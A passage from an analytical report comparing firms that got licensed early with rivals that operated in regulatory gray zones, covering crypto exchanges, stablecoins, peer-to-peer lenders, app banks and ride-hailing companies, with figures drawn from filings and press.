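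Figures are comparable only within a row. The 27% for February 2026 covers only bitcoin, while the 42.7% for that autumn covers all tokens and leaves out every exchange below the top ten, which makes Binance's share look larger. The difference between them is therefore not evidence of a rapid recovery.

Even within a row, the change in share can be misleading. Binance's share of bitcoin trading fell by 50 points from its peak, but that peak was partly artificial because Binance charged no fees on its main bitcoin markets between July 2022 and March 2023. FTX's collapse in November 2022 had also just removed a large competitor. In the last row, Binance's share rose because its rivals' trading fell more than its own. Total trading on the ten exchanges fell from $1.93 trillion to $1.65 trillion, and Binance's part fell from about $747 billion to about $705 billion.

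It is also uncertain how much of Binance's long decline came from enforcement. DL News put its market share at 60% at its peak and about 43% just after the guilty plea, so Binance had already lost a large share before the settlement, in a year when the CFTC and SEC had both sued it. Uncertainty about the lawsuits may have driven away more trading than the penalty did. But Binance also ended free bitcoin trading in the same months, and no one has separated the two effects.

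### A theft as a test of loyalty

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest crypto theft on record. If customers stay with an exchange only because it is convenient, a loss this large should drive many of them out.

Binance halted withdrawals and began to restore them on November 1. In the first nine and a half hours, customers withdrew $3.64 billion more than they deposited, or 2.1% of the $171 billion the exchange held, according to company figures reported by Abrams (2026) in *Binance sees $3.64 billion in net outflows after reopening withdrawals*. Net withdrawals reached $5.6 billion before deposits overtook withdrawals on November 3, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«بينانس» تفقد جزءاً من حصتها السوقية.. والمنافسون يقتنصون الفرص* (2026). Customers had left roughly 97% of their assets on the exchange.

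Some customers had little choice but to stay. On the first day, Binance's status page still listed withdrawals as suspended for 531 of its 552 coins, though bitcoin and ether were partly available. According to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026), Binance also replaced the stolen assets. Customers therefore had less reason to leave. Few exchanges could have covered the loss, and Binance's years of fast growth probably helped it do so.

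Trading moved more than deposits did. According to Kaiko figures reported by Al Bayan, Binance's share of crypto trading fell from about 48% before the theft to 42% in the seven days after it. OKX rose from 11% to 14% and Coinbase from 9% to 9.6%. OKX, which had pleaded guilty the year before, therefore gained five times as much share as Coinbase, which had the longest record of American licenses. OKX was the closer substitute because Coinbase does not offer everything that Binance's customers trade, and many of those customers live in countries where an American license means little.

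Over one 24-hour period, about $4.05 billion left Binance, while only about $368 million flowed into the next ten largest exchanges. The rest probably went to digital wallets that customers control themselves. This evidence covers only a few days, and the theft tested Binance's security, which a license does not guarantee. But it is the clearest sign so far of how well Binance keeps its customers, who barely moved toward Coinbase.

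### What Coinbase earned instead

Binance is private and publishes no accounts, so its revenue cannot be compared with Coinbase's. Coinbase's results depend heavily on market conditions. Its revenue rose 9% to $7.2 billion in 2025, according to Finviz, a financial data site. Its trading volume rose 156% to $5.2 trillion and its share of crypto trading doubled, but its revenue from trading rose only 2%. Part of the extra volume came from Deribit, a derivatives exchange that Coinbase bought that year.

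In the third quarter of 2026, Coinbase's revenue fell about 35% from a year earlier, to $1.22 billion, as traders lost interest in a quiet market. But its share of spot trading rose for the fourth quarter in a row, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Coinbase Q3 2026* (2026). The company put its share of crypto trading at 10.7%, according to a Taiwanese summary of its results, 品傳媒's *Coinbase第三季財報淨利7.19億美元 交易收入年減44%股價重挫* (2026).

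The licenses matter most in the United States, where Coinbase is the largest exchange and Binance's main site is no longer allowed to operate. Binance.US still serves Americans, but the SEC's suit damaged its relationships with other companies. After the suit was dismissed, a spokesperson told Banking Dive that Binance.US could now work on restoring them. This fits the idea that early compliance helps a company mainly because banks and other firms avoid legally risky partners. Yet Coinbase still lists competition from "unregulated or less regulated companies" as a business risk in a filing reproduced by CapEdge.

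Coinbase now also depends less on trading. In the third quarter of 2026, subscriptions and services brought in about 49% of its net revenue. More than half of that, $307 million, came from one kind of product, in which a licensed firm and an unlicensed one have competed since 2018.

### The same contest in dollar tokens

A stablecoin is a token meant to keep the value of a dollar. The issuer takes in dollars, hands out the same number of tokens and promises to buy them back at a dollar each. It invests the dollars, mostly in short-term US government debt, and earns the interest. Circle issues a stablecoin called USDC and shares the interest with Coinbase, which distributes the coin. Tether issues a larger one called USDT and keeps nearly all the interest.

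Circle sought licenses first. It has money-transmitter licenses in every American state that requires one and is registered with FinCEN. Tether launched its token in 2014, four years before Circle's, and never sought those state licenses. It moved from the British Virgin Islands to El Salvador in January 2025 and got a license there. These details come from *USDT vs USDC*, a comparison by Spark, a payments network that carries a competing dollar token, so its judgments need some caution.

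Tether's early trouble with the authorities cost it little. In 2021 it paid $41 million to settle the CFTC's accusation that it had falsely claimed dollars fully backed its tokens, and its group paid New York $18.5 million in a related case. Tether claims to have earned more than $10 billion in 2025. At that rate, it would earn enough to cover both payments in a little over two days.

The two tokens rank differently depending on what is counted.

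| | USDT (Tether) | USDC (Circle) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in circulation, 2026 | About $184 billion | About $73 billion |
| Share of stablecoin trading on centralized exchanges | About 74% | About 15% |
| Payments recorded on blockchains, June 2026 | Second | First |
| Issuer's result for 2025 | More than $10 billion profit (claimed) | $69.5 million loss |

Tether's supply figure fits its report for the first quarter of 2026, which put its liabilities at $183.5 billion. Circle's can be checked against Coinbase's results, which show that Coinbase held an average of $22 billion in USDC during the third quarter. That was about 30% of all USDC, which implies a total of about $73 billion. The ratio of Tether's supply to Circle's, about 2.5 to 1, is more reliable than the published market shares, which count different stablecoins in the total market. Spark gives Tether 59% of the market, and Protos'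 *Tether vs. Circle* gives it 63%.

USDT leads on exchanges because traders everywhere already use it to price and settle trades in other tokens. A trader who switched to USDC would find fewer people to trade with. USDC leads in payments on blockchains, the public ledgers that record transfers, according to "adjusted" figures that try to exclude transfers that aren't payments, such as a company moving money between its own accounts. These figures measure volume, which counts the same money each time it moves. A company that sends the same $1 million back and forth ten times in a day adds $10 million to the volume but only $1 million to the supply. USDC's lead therefore probably reflects heavy use by financial firms and automated programs, and doesn't mean more people use it. Many of USDT's users are in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa, where they hold it as a substitute for dollars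 or send small sums home. For a $50 transfer, the low fees on the blockchain that carries much of USDT matter more than whether an American state has licensed the issuer.

Tether's much larger profit comes only partly from its larger supply. Its claimed profit was more than 5% of the value of its tokens in circulation, a higher return than short-term government debt paid in 2025. Tether holds about $17 billion in gold, whose price rose sharply that year, and $8 billion in bitcoin, whose price fell. Circle holds neither, and it must share its interest income with Coinbase and other partners. Circle's 2025 loss was partly due to one-time stock awards when it listed its shares that June, and it made a $55 million profit in the first quarter of 2026.

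Keeping reserves in a regulated bank, as a careful issuer would be expected to do, did not always protect a stablecoin. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed while it held $3.3 billion of Circle's reserves. Circle's stablecoin, USDC, fell well below a dollar that weekend and recovered after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

### New laws in Europe and America

Two laws now offer Circle some return on its early spending. The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) requires stablecoin issuers to get authorization before offering their coins to the public there. Circle was among the first to get it, and Tether did not apply. Exchanges must stop offering unauthorized stablecoins to keep their own MiCA licenses, so Binance ended spot trading in Tether's USDT for customers in the European Economic Area in March 2025. Coinbase got its MiCA license in June 2025,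 according to its annual report, as quoted in FootnoteFox's *Coinbase Global, Inc. (COIN)*.

Europe is a small part of the market for dollar tokens, though, so Tether could give it up without losing much. Circle's leading euro stablecoin had only about $450 million in circulation in mid-2026. Between July 2025 and July 2026, USDT's share of all stablecoins fell by about three percentage points and USDC's rose by about three. MiCA may have helped, but the shift also followed Circle's stock market listing and the passage of an American law, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

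The US GENIUS Act became law on July 18, 2025. It requires a stablecoin issuer to hold safe, easily sold assets worth at least as much as its tokens, report on them monthly, and answer to a federal or state supervisor. Circle already does most of this. Tether would have to stop backing its tokens with gold and bitcoin, and gold has been one of its more profitable holdings. Like other rules that raise rivals' costs, the law costs least for the firm that complied early.

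To limit the damage, Tether created a second token, USAT, for the American market and hired Bo Hines, a former White House adviser, to run it. The federally chartered Anchorage Digital Bank issues the token, so Tether can enter the country under another firm's license without changing USDT's reserves. Binance tried something similar with Binance.US in 2019, but undermined the arrangement by keeping its best American customers on the main exchange.

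A company that gets its licenses early can lobby as hard as one that doesn't. Tether and Circle both have political connections. According to Protos, Cantor Fitzgerald, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ran before joining the government, looks after much of Tether's reserves. Circle gave money to Trump's inaugural committee. Coinbase reportedly withheld support for a wider crypto bill until legislators restored the ability to pay returns on stablecoins.

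Circle's gains in the United States now depend on how regulators treat USDT. If they make American exchanges drop it, USDC is the obvious replacement, since it is already Coinbase's standard stablecoin. If they let USDT stay, or if its users move to USAT, Circle will have gained much less from its years of licensing. In July 2026, regulators were still writing the detailed rules for the law, which takes effect by January 18, 2027.

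## Did fintech firms gain by getting licensed first?

LendingClub and Prosper are a closer match than Coinbase and Binance. Both were young Californian companies whose nearly identical websites let ordinary people lend money to strangers, and both faced the same American securities law in 2008. LendingClub stopped taking lenders' money that April to register with the SEC. Prosper, then roughly ten times its size, continued until October. By the spring of 2012, LendingClub had arranged about twice as much lending as Prosper. The other fintech comparisons are less closely matched, and the best known, Revolut against the British app banks, is evidence against an advantage from getting licensed first.

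### Two lending websites and one law

On either site, a person who wanted to borrow up to $25,000 posted a request, and many lenders each put up part of the money. Prosper let lenders bid the interest rate down in an auction, while LendingClub set it by formula. A partner, WebBank of Utah, made the loan and passed it on. Each lender received a promissory note that paid out only if the borrower repaid. Both companies made their money from fees. Prosper charged borrowers 1 to 3% at the start and lenders 1% a year.

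Lending Club and Prosper had both assumed that the authorities would treat them much like banking intermediaries, according to Future Nexus' *A Look Back at the Lending Club and Prosper Quiet Periods* (2011). The SEC decided that their notes were securities, which companies must register before offering to the public. Its order against Prosper (SEC, 2008) applied a 1946 Supreme Court test, under which people hold an investment contract if they put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from someone else's efforts. Prosper's lenders never learned who the borrowers were, so they depended on Prosper to rate them, collect payments and pursue late ones. Prosper did not check borrowers' incomes or jobs, and no other regulator protected lenders from false statements.

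Neither company was fully licensed before it launched. LendingClub opened in May 2007 and sold about $7.4 million of unregistered loans to outside lenders before it stopped. Prosper held one license, as a California finance lender, from December 2005, two months before its site opened. It also applied to register securities in Tennessee in November 2007, according to an order by the Tennessee Commissioner of Commerce and Insurance. The two companies differed in 2008 in that LendingClub stopped selling while it waited for approval and Prosper did not.

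Prosper stopped lending on October 16, 2008, 39 days before the SEC issued its order, so the SEC did not shut it down, although people often say it did. By the time of the order, state regulators were investigating too.

### What each closure cost

LendingClub was closed to lenders from April 7 to October 13, 2008. LendingClub's *Form S-1* (2008), the registration document it filed that June, explains that borrowers could still apply during the closure. LendingClub kept its borrowers by funding their loans itself, partly with borrowed money, and put about $6 million into these loans between April and December.

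Prosper closed its site to both borrowers and lenders for almost nine months, until July 13, 2009. It tried to reopen only to Californians in late April, but gave up after ten days without issuing any notes.

The pause strained LendingClub badly. Its overhead in the last nine months of 2008 was $5.9 million, three times the figure for the same months of 2007, and its net loss more than doubled to $9.6 million, according to LendingClub's *Form 10-Q* (2009), a quarterly report. Registration accounted for only part of that spending. Finovate's *Lending Club Teams with EntrustCAMA to Offer Self-Directed IRA Option* put the cost of the SEC paperwork in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and reported that Prosper had been taking LendingClub's market share in the meantime. At the end of the year LendingClub had $3.2 million in cash, less than half of what its operations had used since April,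 and several bloggers had already declared it finished. If its investors had given up that autumn, people would now cite LendingClub as proof that stopping to register kills a startup.

They stayed, and LendingClub overtook Prosper. The figures below come from the two companies' filings, including LendingClub's *Form 10-K* for the years to March 2010 and March 2012 and Prosper's *Form 10-K/A* for 2011.

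| | LendingClub | Prosper |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | May 2007 | February 2006 |
| Lent before closing | About $14 million | About $174 million |
| Closed to lenders | 189 days | 270 days |
| Lent in a full year, starting five and a half months after reopening | $67.1 million | $26.9 million |
| Lent in the following year or two | $470 million (two years) | $75.1 million (one year) |
| Total since opening | $570 million (March 2012) | $290 million (December 2011) |

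The fourth row is the fairest comparison because it measures each company from its own reopening. LendingClub went from about $1.4 million a month before its closure to $5.6 million a month after reopening. Prosper averaged more than $5 million a month before closing and $2.2 million afterward.

### Why LendingClub pulled ahead

Much of LendingClub's advantage came from timing. It reopened on October 13, 2008, and Prosper closed three days later. A smaller rival, Loanio, suspended its business after the SEC's order against Prosper. Its founder said in Finovate's *Loanio Shuts Down* that nobody from the government had contacted the company, but that the order and LendingClub's registration had removed any doubt about the law. For nearly nine months, LendingClub had little direct competition while banks were cutting back on consumer credit and people were looking for other places to borrow.

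LendingClub could not have planned that. If Prosper had also stopped in April and reopened in October, LendingClub would have gained nothing on it. And if Prosper had persuaded the SEC to take a milder view of the notes, LendingClub would have given up half a year and a good deal of money for a registration that its main competitor did not need.

Prosper may also have declined because lenders lost money on its loans, which gave them a reason to leave that had nothing to do with the SEC. By March 2009, 27.4% of all the loans it had ever made had at some point been more than 30 days late, according to Prosper's *Amendment No. 6 to Form S-1* (2009). In its early years the site accepted borrowers with credit scores below 600, which lenders generally regard as poor, and it raised the minimum to 640 when it reopened. LendingClub's minimum in 2010 was 660, and only about a tenth of the people who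 had applied since its own reopening had received a loan. Roughly a tenth of its loans had been more than 30 days late by then. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since LendingClub's loans were about a year old on average and many of Prosper's were older.

The effects of Prosper's closure and its new minimum score are hard to separate. The minimum score would have shrunk Prosper's lending in 2010 even if the site had never closed. The closure plausibly explains the size of LendingClub's head start with lenders, who had one registered site to choose from for most of a year.

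Prosper also had to pay settlements. The SEC's order carried no fine, but a week later NASAA (2008), the association of state securities regulators, announced a $1 million settlement with the company. Prosper's customers had sued it in 2008, and Renton (2013), in *Class Action Lawsuit Against Prosper Has Been Settled*, reported that it would pay them $10 million over three years. At 3%, the top of Prosper's range, origination fees on $174 million of loans would have come to $5.2 million, and the yearly fee to lenders would have added perhaps $3 million. Prosper therefore probably paid more in settlements over its unregistered period than it had earned in fees.

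LendingClub had the same exposure on a much smaller scale. It told investors that lenders might be entitled to their money back, and estimated the possible loss at $0 to $6.1 million. Stopping in April capped that figure. In terms of the earlier break-even calculation, LendingClub gave up part of its head start while the potential penalty was still small.

### Registration as a barrier to others

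The registration rule that had nearly put LendingClub and Prosper out of business ended up helping both by raising rivals' costs. Future Nexus estimated in 2011 that a newcomer would need more than $1 million in legal fees alone to register, and called the result an oligopoly. Pertuity, another lending site, had already closed, and in July 2011 the GAO, which audits for Congress, counted only LendingClub and Prosper as major for-profit platforms. As far as the record shows, neither company had lobbied for the rule.

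Verstein argued in *The Misregulation of Person-to-Person Lending* that the SEC had misunderstood the business and that its rule made the business less safe and more costly. If he was right, LendingClub's registration gave it permission to trade but was a poor measure of its safety. That permission was also partial, because customers in about half the states could not invest in new loans through either company after the reopening.

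Registration also became less valuable over time. It had kept LendingClub in business and ahead of its competitors while small lenders mattered, but the company came to rely mostly on other funding. By the time LendingClub listed its shares in December 2014, it had arranged more than $6 billion of loans and described itself as the world's largest online marketplace of its kind. According to its prospectus, only about $1.8 billion of that had come through the registered notes. The rest came through a trust and sales of whole loans, mostly to large investors. LendingClub stopped selling the notes to the public at the end of 2020.

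### LendingClub's own scandal

In May 2016 LendingClub's founder and chief executive, Renaud Laplanche, resigned. An internal review had found that the company sold one large investor $22 million of loans that did not meet the investor's conditions, and that staff had changed the application dates on about $3 million of them. Laplanche had also failed to tell the board about his stake in a fund that the company was considering investing in. LendingClub's shares fell by about a third in a day, and some big investors stopped buying loans until they had checked the company's records.

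In 2018 the SEC found that LendingClub's fund-management arm had used its clients' money to buy loans that other investors did not want, and had adjusted the funds' reported returns. The fund manager paid $4 million and Laplanche paid $200,000. LendingClub paid $125 million to settle shareholder lawsuits.

So the company that stopped voluntarily in 2008 had weak controls by 2015, when it was much larger and under pressure to keep growing. Prosper did no better. For almost two years it told tens of thousands of investors that they had earned more than they had, according to the SEC's *Silicon Valley Company Settles Fraud Charge for Misstating Returns to Investors*, and it paid a $3 million penalty in 2019.

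LendingClub recovered. It bought a bank in 2021, which gave it a banking license, and by 2025 it had arranged more than $100 billion of loans, according to a shareholder document reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. Prosper remains a smaller, private company. LendingClub kept its early lead, but the 2016 losses were far larger than anything either company paid over registration.

### Revolut, Monzo and Starling

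The British comparison shows the opposite. Starling got its banking license in July 2016, before it opened its app to the public. Monzo got a restricted license a month later and a full one in April 2017. Revolut, which had launched in 2015, chose electronic money instead.

Revolut was licensed as an electronic money firm, under lighter rules than a bank's. Such a firm must check its customers' identities and keep their money separate from its own. It may not lend that money out, and its customers have no deposit insurance if it fails. But it needs far less capital than a bank, and until Britain left the EU, a British license of this kind was valid across the bloc. Revolut used it to sell cheap currency exchange and travel cards in one country after another. It added an EU banking license, issued through Lithuania, in December 2018.

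Revolut's delay came in Britain, its home market. It applied for a license there in 2021, got a restricted one in July 2024, and got the full one 20 months later. Under the restricted license, it could hold only £50,000 of deposits in total. One obstacle was its bookkeeping. The auditor of its 2021 accounts could not verify about £477 million of revenue, three-quarters of the total, and the accounts came out months late.

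The annual results below are for 2024 at Revolut and for the year to March 2025 at the other two.

| | Revolut | Monzo | Starling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 52.5 million | 12.2 million | 4.6 million accounts |
| Revenue | £3.1 billion | £1.2 billion | £714 million |
| Profit before tax | £1.1 billion | £60 million | £223 million |
| Customers' money held | £30 billion | £16.6 billion | £12.1 billion |
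| Latest valuation by investors | $75 billion (2025) | $5.9 billion (2024) | £2.5 billion (2022) |
| Main fine over financial crime controls | €3.5 million | £21.1 million | £29 million |

Revolut leads on every measure of size, and unlike Birch, the invented gray-zone firm, it also leads on revenue. But only about 11 million of its customers were in Britain in early 2025, slightly fewer than Monzo had. Its lead comes from customers abroad, where Monzo and Starling hardly competed. After Britain left the EU, a British banking license did not help a bank open in Poland or Spain, and a young bank has to hold more capital as it grows, which makes rapid expansion expensive.

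Monzo and Starling seem to have built deeper relationships with their customers because they had banking licenses. The average Starling account held about £2,600, the average Monzo customer about £1,400 and the average Revolut customer less than £600. People are more willing to have their salary paid into an insured bank account, but Revolut's average is also low because many of its customers live in poorer countries. Starling earned about £155 per account and Revolut about £60 per customer.

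The fines also don't support the idea that an early license leads to fewer penalties. Starling's case was much like Monzo's. The FCA fined it in October 2024 after it had opened more than 54,000 accounts for about 49,000 high-risk customers, breaching a restriction it had accepted in 2021. Its software had also been checking customers against only a fraction of the official sanctions list since 2017. The Bank of Lithuania fined Revolut in 2025 for weaknesses in its money-laundering controls. This was the smallest of the three fines, although Revolut was by far the largest company. Different regulators set the amounts, so they are a poor measure of which firm was safest.

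### Zenefits and the cost of a shortcut

Zenefits gave small American companies free software for managing their staff and made its money as their health insurance broker. It opened in 2013, and by May 2015 investors had valued it at $4.5 billion. States require a license to sell insurance, but Zenefits hired salespeople faster than it could train them, and some sold policies in states where they had no license.

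California also required new brokers to complete 52 hours of online study before the exam. Zenefits' founder, Parker Conrad, had written a program that kept the course's clock running while the student did something else. Conrad resigned in February 2016 when the company disclosed its compliance failures. California's insurance department imposed a $7 million penalty that November, half of it suspended. Investors lowered the company's valuation to $2 billion and received extra shares in return for giving up the right to sue.

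The penalty was tiny compared with the fall in value, and the required training was cheap. Assuming $50 an hour, 52 hours of training costs $2,600 per person, or $2.6 million for a thousand salespeople. Zenefits risked a business worth billions to save a few million dollars and some weeks of hiring time. The law was settled and Zenefits had no plan to change it, so this was ordinary rule-breaking and a weak test of the gray zone.

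Some of the fall in value had other causes. Zenefits was missing its sales targets before the scandal, and investors were turning cautious about unprofitable startups. Zenefits gave up its insurance brokerage business in 2017, and later owners folded what remained into a larger payroll company. The shortcut hurt the company much more than its founder, Conrad, who started a competitor, Rippling, that investors valued at $16.8 billion in 2025.

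### N26 and the growth cap

N26, a licensed app-based bank in Berlin, outgrew its controls. It got its full German banking license in 2016, about the same time as Starling, and could sell across the EU from the start. BaFin, the German financial regulator, fined it €4.25 million in 2021 for reporting suspicious transactions late. That autumn BaFin also limited N26 to 50,000 new customers a month, down from the roughly 170,000 it had reportedly been adding.

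The cap lasted until June 2024, though BaFin raised it slightly toward the end. If demand had held steady, N26 would have turned away more than 3 million people. That is an upper estimate, because some would have faced a waiting list and come back later, and growth was slowing across the industry as interest rates rose. BaFin also fined N26 €9.2 million in 2024 for more late reports.

Revolut grew from about 18 million customers at the end of 2021 to more than 50 million at the end of 2024. It had competed directly with N26 in Germany, France and Spain. The growth cap probably cost N26 far more than both fines together. N26 was exposed to the cap because a bank's supervisor can order it to grow more slowly, and the bank cannot refuse without risking its license. Electronic money firms are also supervised, though usually less intrusively. An unlicensed company such as Binance had no supervisor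 to give such an order.

### Synapse and other people's licenses

LendingClub and Prosper used WebBank's license to make loans, and the arrangement held up. It let LendingClub offer loans on the same terms across most of the country without separate permission from each state. WebBank made the loans itself, under its own credit rules, and the platforms kept records of who was owed what.

Synapse, which had no banking license, connected fintech apps such as the savings app Yotta to partner banks such as Evolve Bank & Trust. It moved money between them and kept the ledger of what each customer owned. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. The next month Evolve lost access to Synapse's systems and stopped payments, and more than 100,000 people were locked out of about $265 million.

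The court-appointed trustee, a former head of the US deposit insurance agency, compared the ledger with the banks' records and found that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers were owed. Deposit insurance did not cover the gap, because it pays out when a bank fails, and none of the banks had failed. In one later reconciliation, Evolve offered about 13,700 Yotta customers a total of $11.8 million, though they had deposited $64.9 million.

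The apps worked through licensed banks, as a cautious founder might, but they had neither their own licenses nor control over the records that the banks' licenses were supposed to guarantee. Launching this way is quick and cheap, and the arrangement can last for years if the licensed firm does the work its license covers, as with WebBank. But the license offers much less protection than it appears to when a third company keeps the books.

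### What the pairs agree and disagree on

In both cases where a closure or a cap did serious damage, a competitor was free to take the customers. LendingClub gained from Prosper's closure because it had already reopened, and N26 suffered under its cap because Revolut had none. A restriction on the whole market at once would have changed relative positions much less, as was the case for the two lenders once both had registered.

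Getting licensed did not prevent misconduct or weak controls for long. LendingClub, Prosper, Monzo, Starling and N26 all paid penalties for conduct that occurred after they were licensed. Except at Prosper, the failures came during or just after very fast growth.

The real conflict is between Prosper and Revolut. Both moved first under a lighter permission and grew quickly, but Prosper lost its lead within about three years of closing, while Revolut has kept its lead for a decade. The most convincing explanation is the difference in what their permissions covered. Revolut could legally sell its main products, currency exchange and card payments, as an electronic money firm, so waiting for a banking license delayed its lending but did not stop its sales. Prosper's lender license did not cover the notes that made up its entire business, so it had nothing else to sell when the SEC took that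 view. Many of Prosper's lenders had also lost money, so a better license might not have saved its lead.

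## Did ride-hailing firms that waited for permission lose?

Uber complained that it lost business by waiting, but it waited only about a year. It opened in San Francisco in 2010 with licensed limousine drivers. In 2012 two local rivals, Sidecar and Lyft, began offering rides from ordinary people in their own cars, without licenses. Uber followed in 2013, after officials had failed to stop them, and went on to take more than two-thirds of the American market. Sidecar, which had moved first, closed at the end of 2015. Taxi companies fared worst. They had held permits all along, but they could not put more cars on the road without the city's consent.

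### Three apps in San Francisco

A ride-hailing app finds the passenger a nearby driver, sets the fare, collects it and keeps a share. Ride-hailing has a network effect because more drivers mean shorter waits, which attract more passengers. More passengers then attract more drivers.

San Francisco badly needed a ride-hailing service. *How Ridesourcing went from 'Rogue' to Mainstream in San Francisco*, a Harvard case study by Flores Dewey and Rayle (2016), recounts that when researchers made 588 test calls for taxis in 2001, only 237 cabs came. The manager of Luxor Cab recalled losing 50,000 orders a month because he had no car to send. Luxor had a booking app in 2008, two years before Uber, but it never caught on, partly because it covered so few taxis. The city's cap on permits kept the licensed firms from using the technology to grow.

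Limousines had no such cap. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licensed any operator that met its safety and insurance rules, as long as passengers booked ahead. Uber, then called UberCab, treated a tap on a phone as a booking, even if the car was only minutes away. It began with ten drivers and charged on average 50% more than a taxi.

Uber was only partly licensed, since its drivers had licenses but the company had no carrier permit. The state ordered it to stop for that reason in October 2010, and the city's taxi regulator objected to "Cab" in its name. Uber dropped the word, kept operating, and heard little more from either agency for two years. In that time it raised more than $12 million and opened in New York, Seattle, Chicago and Paris. Like Revolut with its electronic money license, Uber could grow with a product that was close enough to legal.

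Before launching in 2012, Sidecar and Lyft executives read the rules, talked to regulators and concluded that complying would ruin the business. They expected that casual drivers would not go through the limousine licensing process and that the city would never issue enough taxi permits. Neither company applied. Their investors wanted fast growth, and a pause would have let competitors overtake them.

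Instead they claimed an exemption that California gives to carpools. Passengers paid "suggested donations" rather than fares. Sidecar also required passengers to enter a destination so it could argue that the driver was already going that way. Its lawyer told regulators that it had "constrained" itself to be legal. The state did not accept the exemption claim, and the agency's policy director recalled that her colleagues laughed at the companies' arguments.

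According to CPUC officials, Uber executives came to the agency in June 2012 and demanded that it shut down Lyft, saying that Uber would otherwise compete on the same terms. On July 4, Uber added UberX, a cheaper option that it said used licensed drivers in hybrid cars.

The state ordered Sidecar and Lyft to stop in August, and in November it fined all three companies $20,000 each for failings such as having no proof of insurance. Jack Hagan, who ran the CPUC's enforcement division, planned to follow up with fines of $50,000 a day. At that rate, 200 days of fines would have used up the $10 million Sidecar had just raised.

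Hagan never got that far. San Francisco's mayor, Ed Lee, wanted the city to be a home for technology companies and kept its taxi regulator out of the dispute. The CPUC's president, Michael Peevey, had tried Uber and liked it. The companies had argued only that the rules didn't apply to them, but now they also tried to change the rules, a strategy that Pollman and Barry call regulatory entrepreneurship. They hired well-connected lobbyists, and more than 6,000 people signed a petition. In December the CPUC began to write new rules and offered to let the companies operate in the meantime if they met temporary safety requirements.

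The firms held out for weeks because they feared that any insurance or background check they accepted early would become the permanent standard. A firm expecting new rules may therefore avoid good controls even when it can afford them. In late January 2013 the firms agreed to carry insurance and check drivers' criminal records, and the California Public Utilities Commission suspended its orders and voided the fines. Sidecar received provisional permission about seven months after its public launch and had paid no penalty.

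### "To its own disadvantage"

Uber's *Principled Innovation*, a policy paper dated April 12, 2013, explains why the company followed its rivals in using unlicensed drivers. Uber argued that regulators in most cities had chosen not to act against these drivers, which created one-sided competition that Uber had stayed out of "to its own disadvantage". It said Sidecar and Lyft were betting that Uber would be too wary of regulators to follow them, and that regulators would move too slowly to stop them before the public was on their side.

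From then on, Uber would offer rides in private cars wherever a competitor had done so for 30 days without direct enforcement against "transportation providers". It would treat the lack of enforcement as "tacit approval". Where officials enforced the law clearly and consistently within the 30 days, it would stay out. It also promised $1 million of insurance per incident and stricter background checks than any local regulator required.

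Uber wrote the paper to justify entering, so its claim of restraint needs checking. Uber said it could have used regulation to thwart its competitors but had chosen to compete instead. Ten months earlier, according to CPUC officials, it had asked for that kind of help against Lyft. Uber gave no figures for the business it had lost, and UberX had been running since the previous summer, though officially with licensed drivers.

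The 30-day test also favored Uber. Public agencies rarely identify a new service, decide which rules apply and punish someone within a month. In San Francisco, the state's first order to Sidecar and Lyft came about two months after Sidecar's public launch, so Uber would have counted the city as approved before the regulator acted. The test referred to transportation providers, which in Uber's usage meant drivers, so a warning letter to the company might not have counted as enforcement.

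The paper is still good evidence of how competition changes a firm's willingness to comply. Uber had a legal business, money and a reason to want the law enforced. But nobody enforced it, and rivals signed up drivers and passengers at lower prices while Uber stayed legal. Uber gave up on staying legal within about a year.

### After California changed the rules

In September 2013 the CPUC unanimously created a new kind of permit, for a "transportation network company". The permit went to the company, which could add as many drivers as it liked and set its own fares. In return it had to check drivers' criminal and driving records, have each car pass a 19-point inspection, carry $1 million of insurance and pay the state a third of 1% of its revenue. Uber's earlier use of licensed limousines gave it no advantage under these rules, and its drivers no longer needed the licenses that some of them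 had paid for.

The table shows where the three companies stood two years later. The funding and city counts come from Flores Dewey and Rayle.

| | Uber | Lyft | Sidecar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began in San Francisco | 2010, licensed limousines | 2012, private cars | 2012, private cars |
| Raised from investors by 2015 | $6.9 billion | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Cities served, mid-2015 | 300 | 60 | 10 |
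| Outcome | Market leader | Distant second | Closed December 2015 |

Sidecar's early start did little to help it without enough money. In the winter of 2012–13 it was still close to Lyft, with a latest funding round of $10 million to Lyft's $15 million. But ride-hailing companies were paying bonuses to drivers and discounting fares in every new city, and Sidecar, with $35 million, could not keep that up against a competitor with nearly 200 times as much. It stopped carrying passengers on December 31, 2015, and General Motors bought its assets a few weeks later.

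Uber's lead, by contrast, probably came partly from its years of using licensed cars. When it turned to private cars, it already had customers, staff and investors in many cities. *Regulatory Distortion* (Anil and Ellison, 2022) put its share of the American market at 68%, before driverless taxis such as Waymo's had taken many passengers. But Uber also had unusually aggressive managers and generous investors, and no one can say how well it would have done if it had started with private cars in 2010.

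The clearest losers were firms with taxi permits. Monthly taxi trips in San Francisco fell by roughly two-thirds, from about 2.5 million in 2012 to 870,000 in 2014. The permits had protected these firms from competition with one another and with newcomers who obeyed the law. Once the state let in companies with no limit on drivers, the permits held taxis to fixed fares and fewer cars than their new competitors.

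Quick legalization had a downside for other people. On New Year's Eve 2013, an UberX driver hit and killed a six-year-old girl, Sophia Liu. He had the app open but no passenger, and Uber's insurance, which met the new rules, did not cover the accident. California closed this insurance gap in September 2014. Uber also withheld trip data that its permit required, and the CPUC fined it $7.3 million in July 2015, about 0.1% of the money it had raised.

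### Austin, where the compliant firms had the city to themselves

Austin, Texas, is the nearest thing to an experiment, because the rules changed twice in about a year. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on the campaign, lost the vote, and left in May 2016 rather than have their drivers fingerprinted. They objected mainly to the delay. *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition* (Paik, Kang and Seamans, 2019) reports from interviews that Uber regarded fingerprinting as the most burdensome rule it faced. Uber's own contractor finished a background check in two to four days. For fingerprinting, a driver had to book an appointment with the police and then wait four to eight weeks, and many people who want to drive a few hours a week will not wait two months.

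RideAustin, a nonprofit founded by local technology executives, was one of the smaller companies that accepted the rule. It started in June 2016 and took no cut of standard fares. More than a dozen others were operating or preparing to open within six weeks of the departure, according to *The Austin Ride-Hail Chronicles*, a June 2017 opinion post from Austin Startups.

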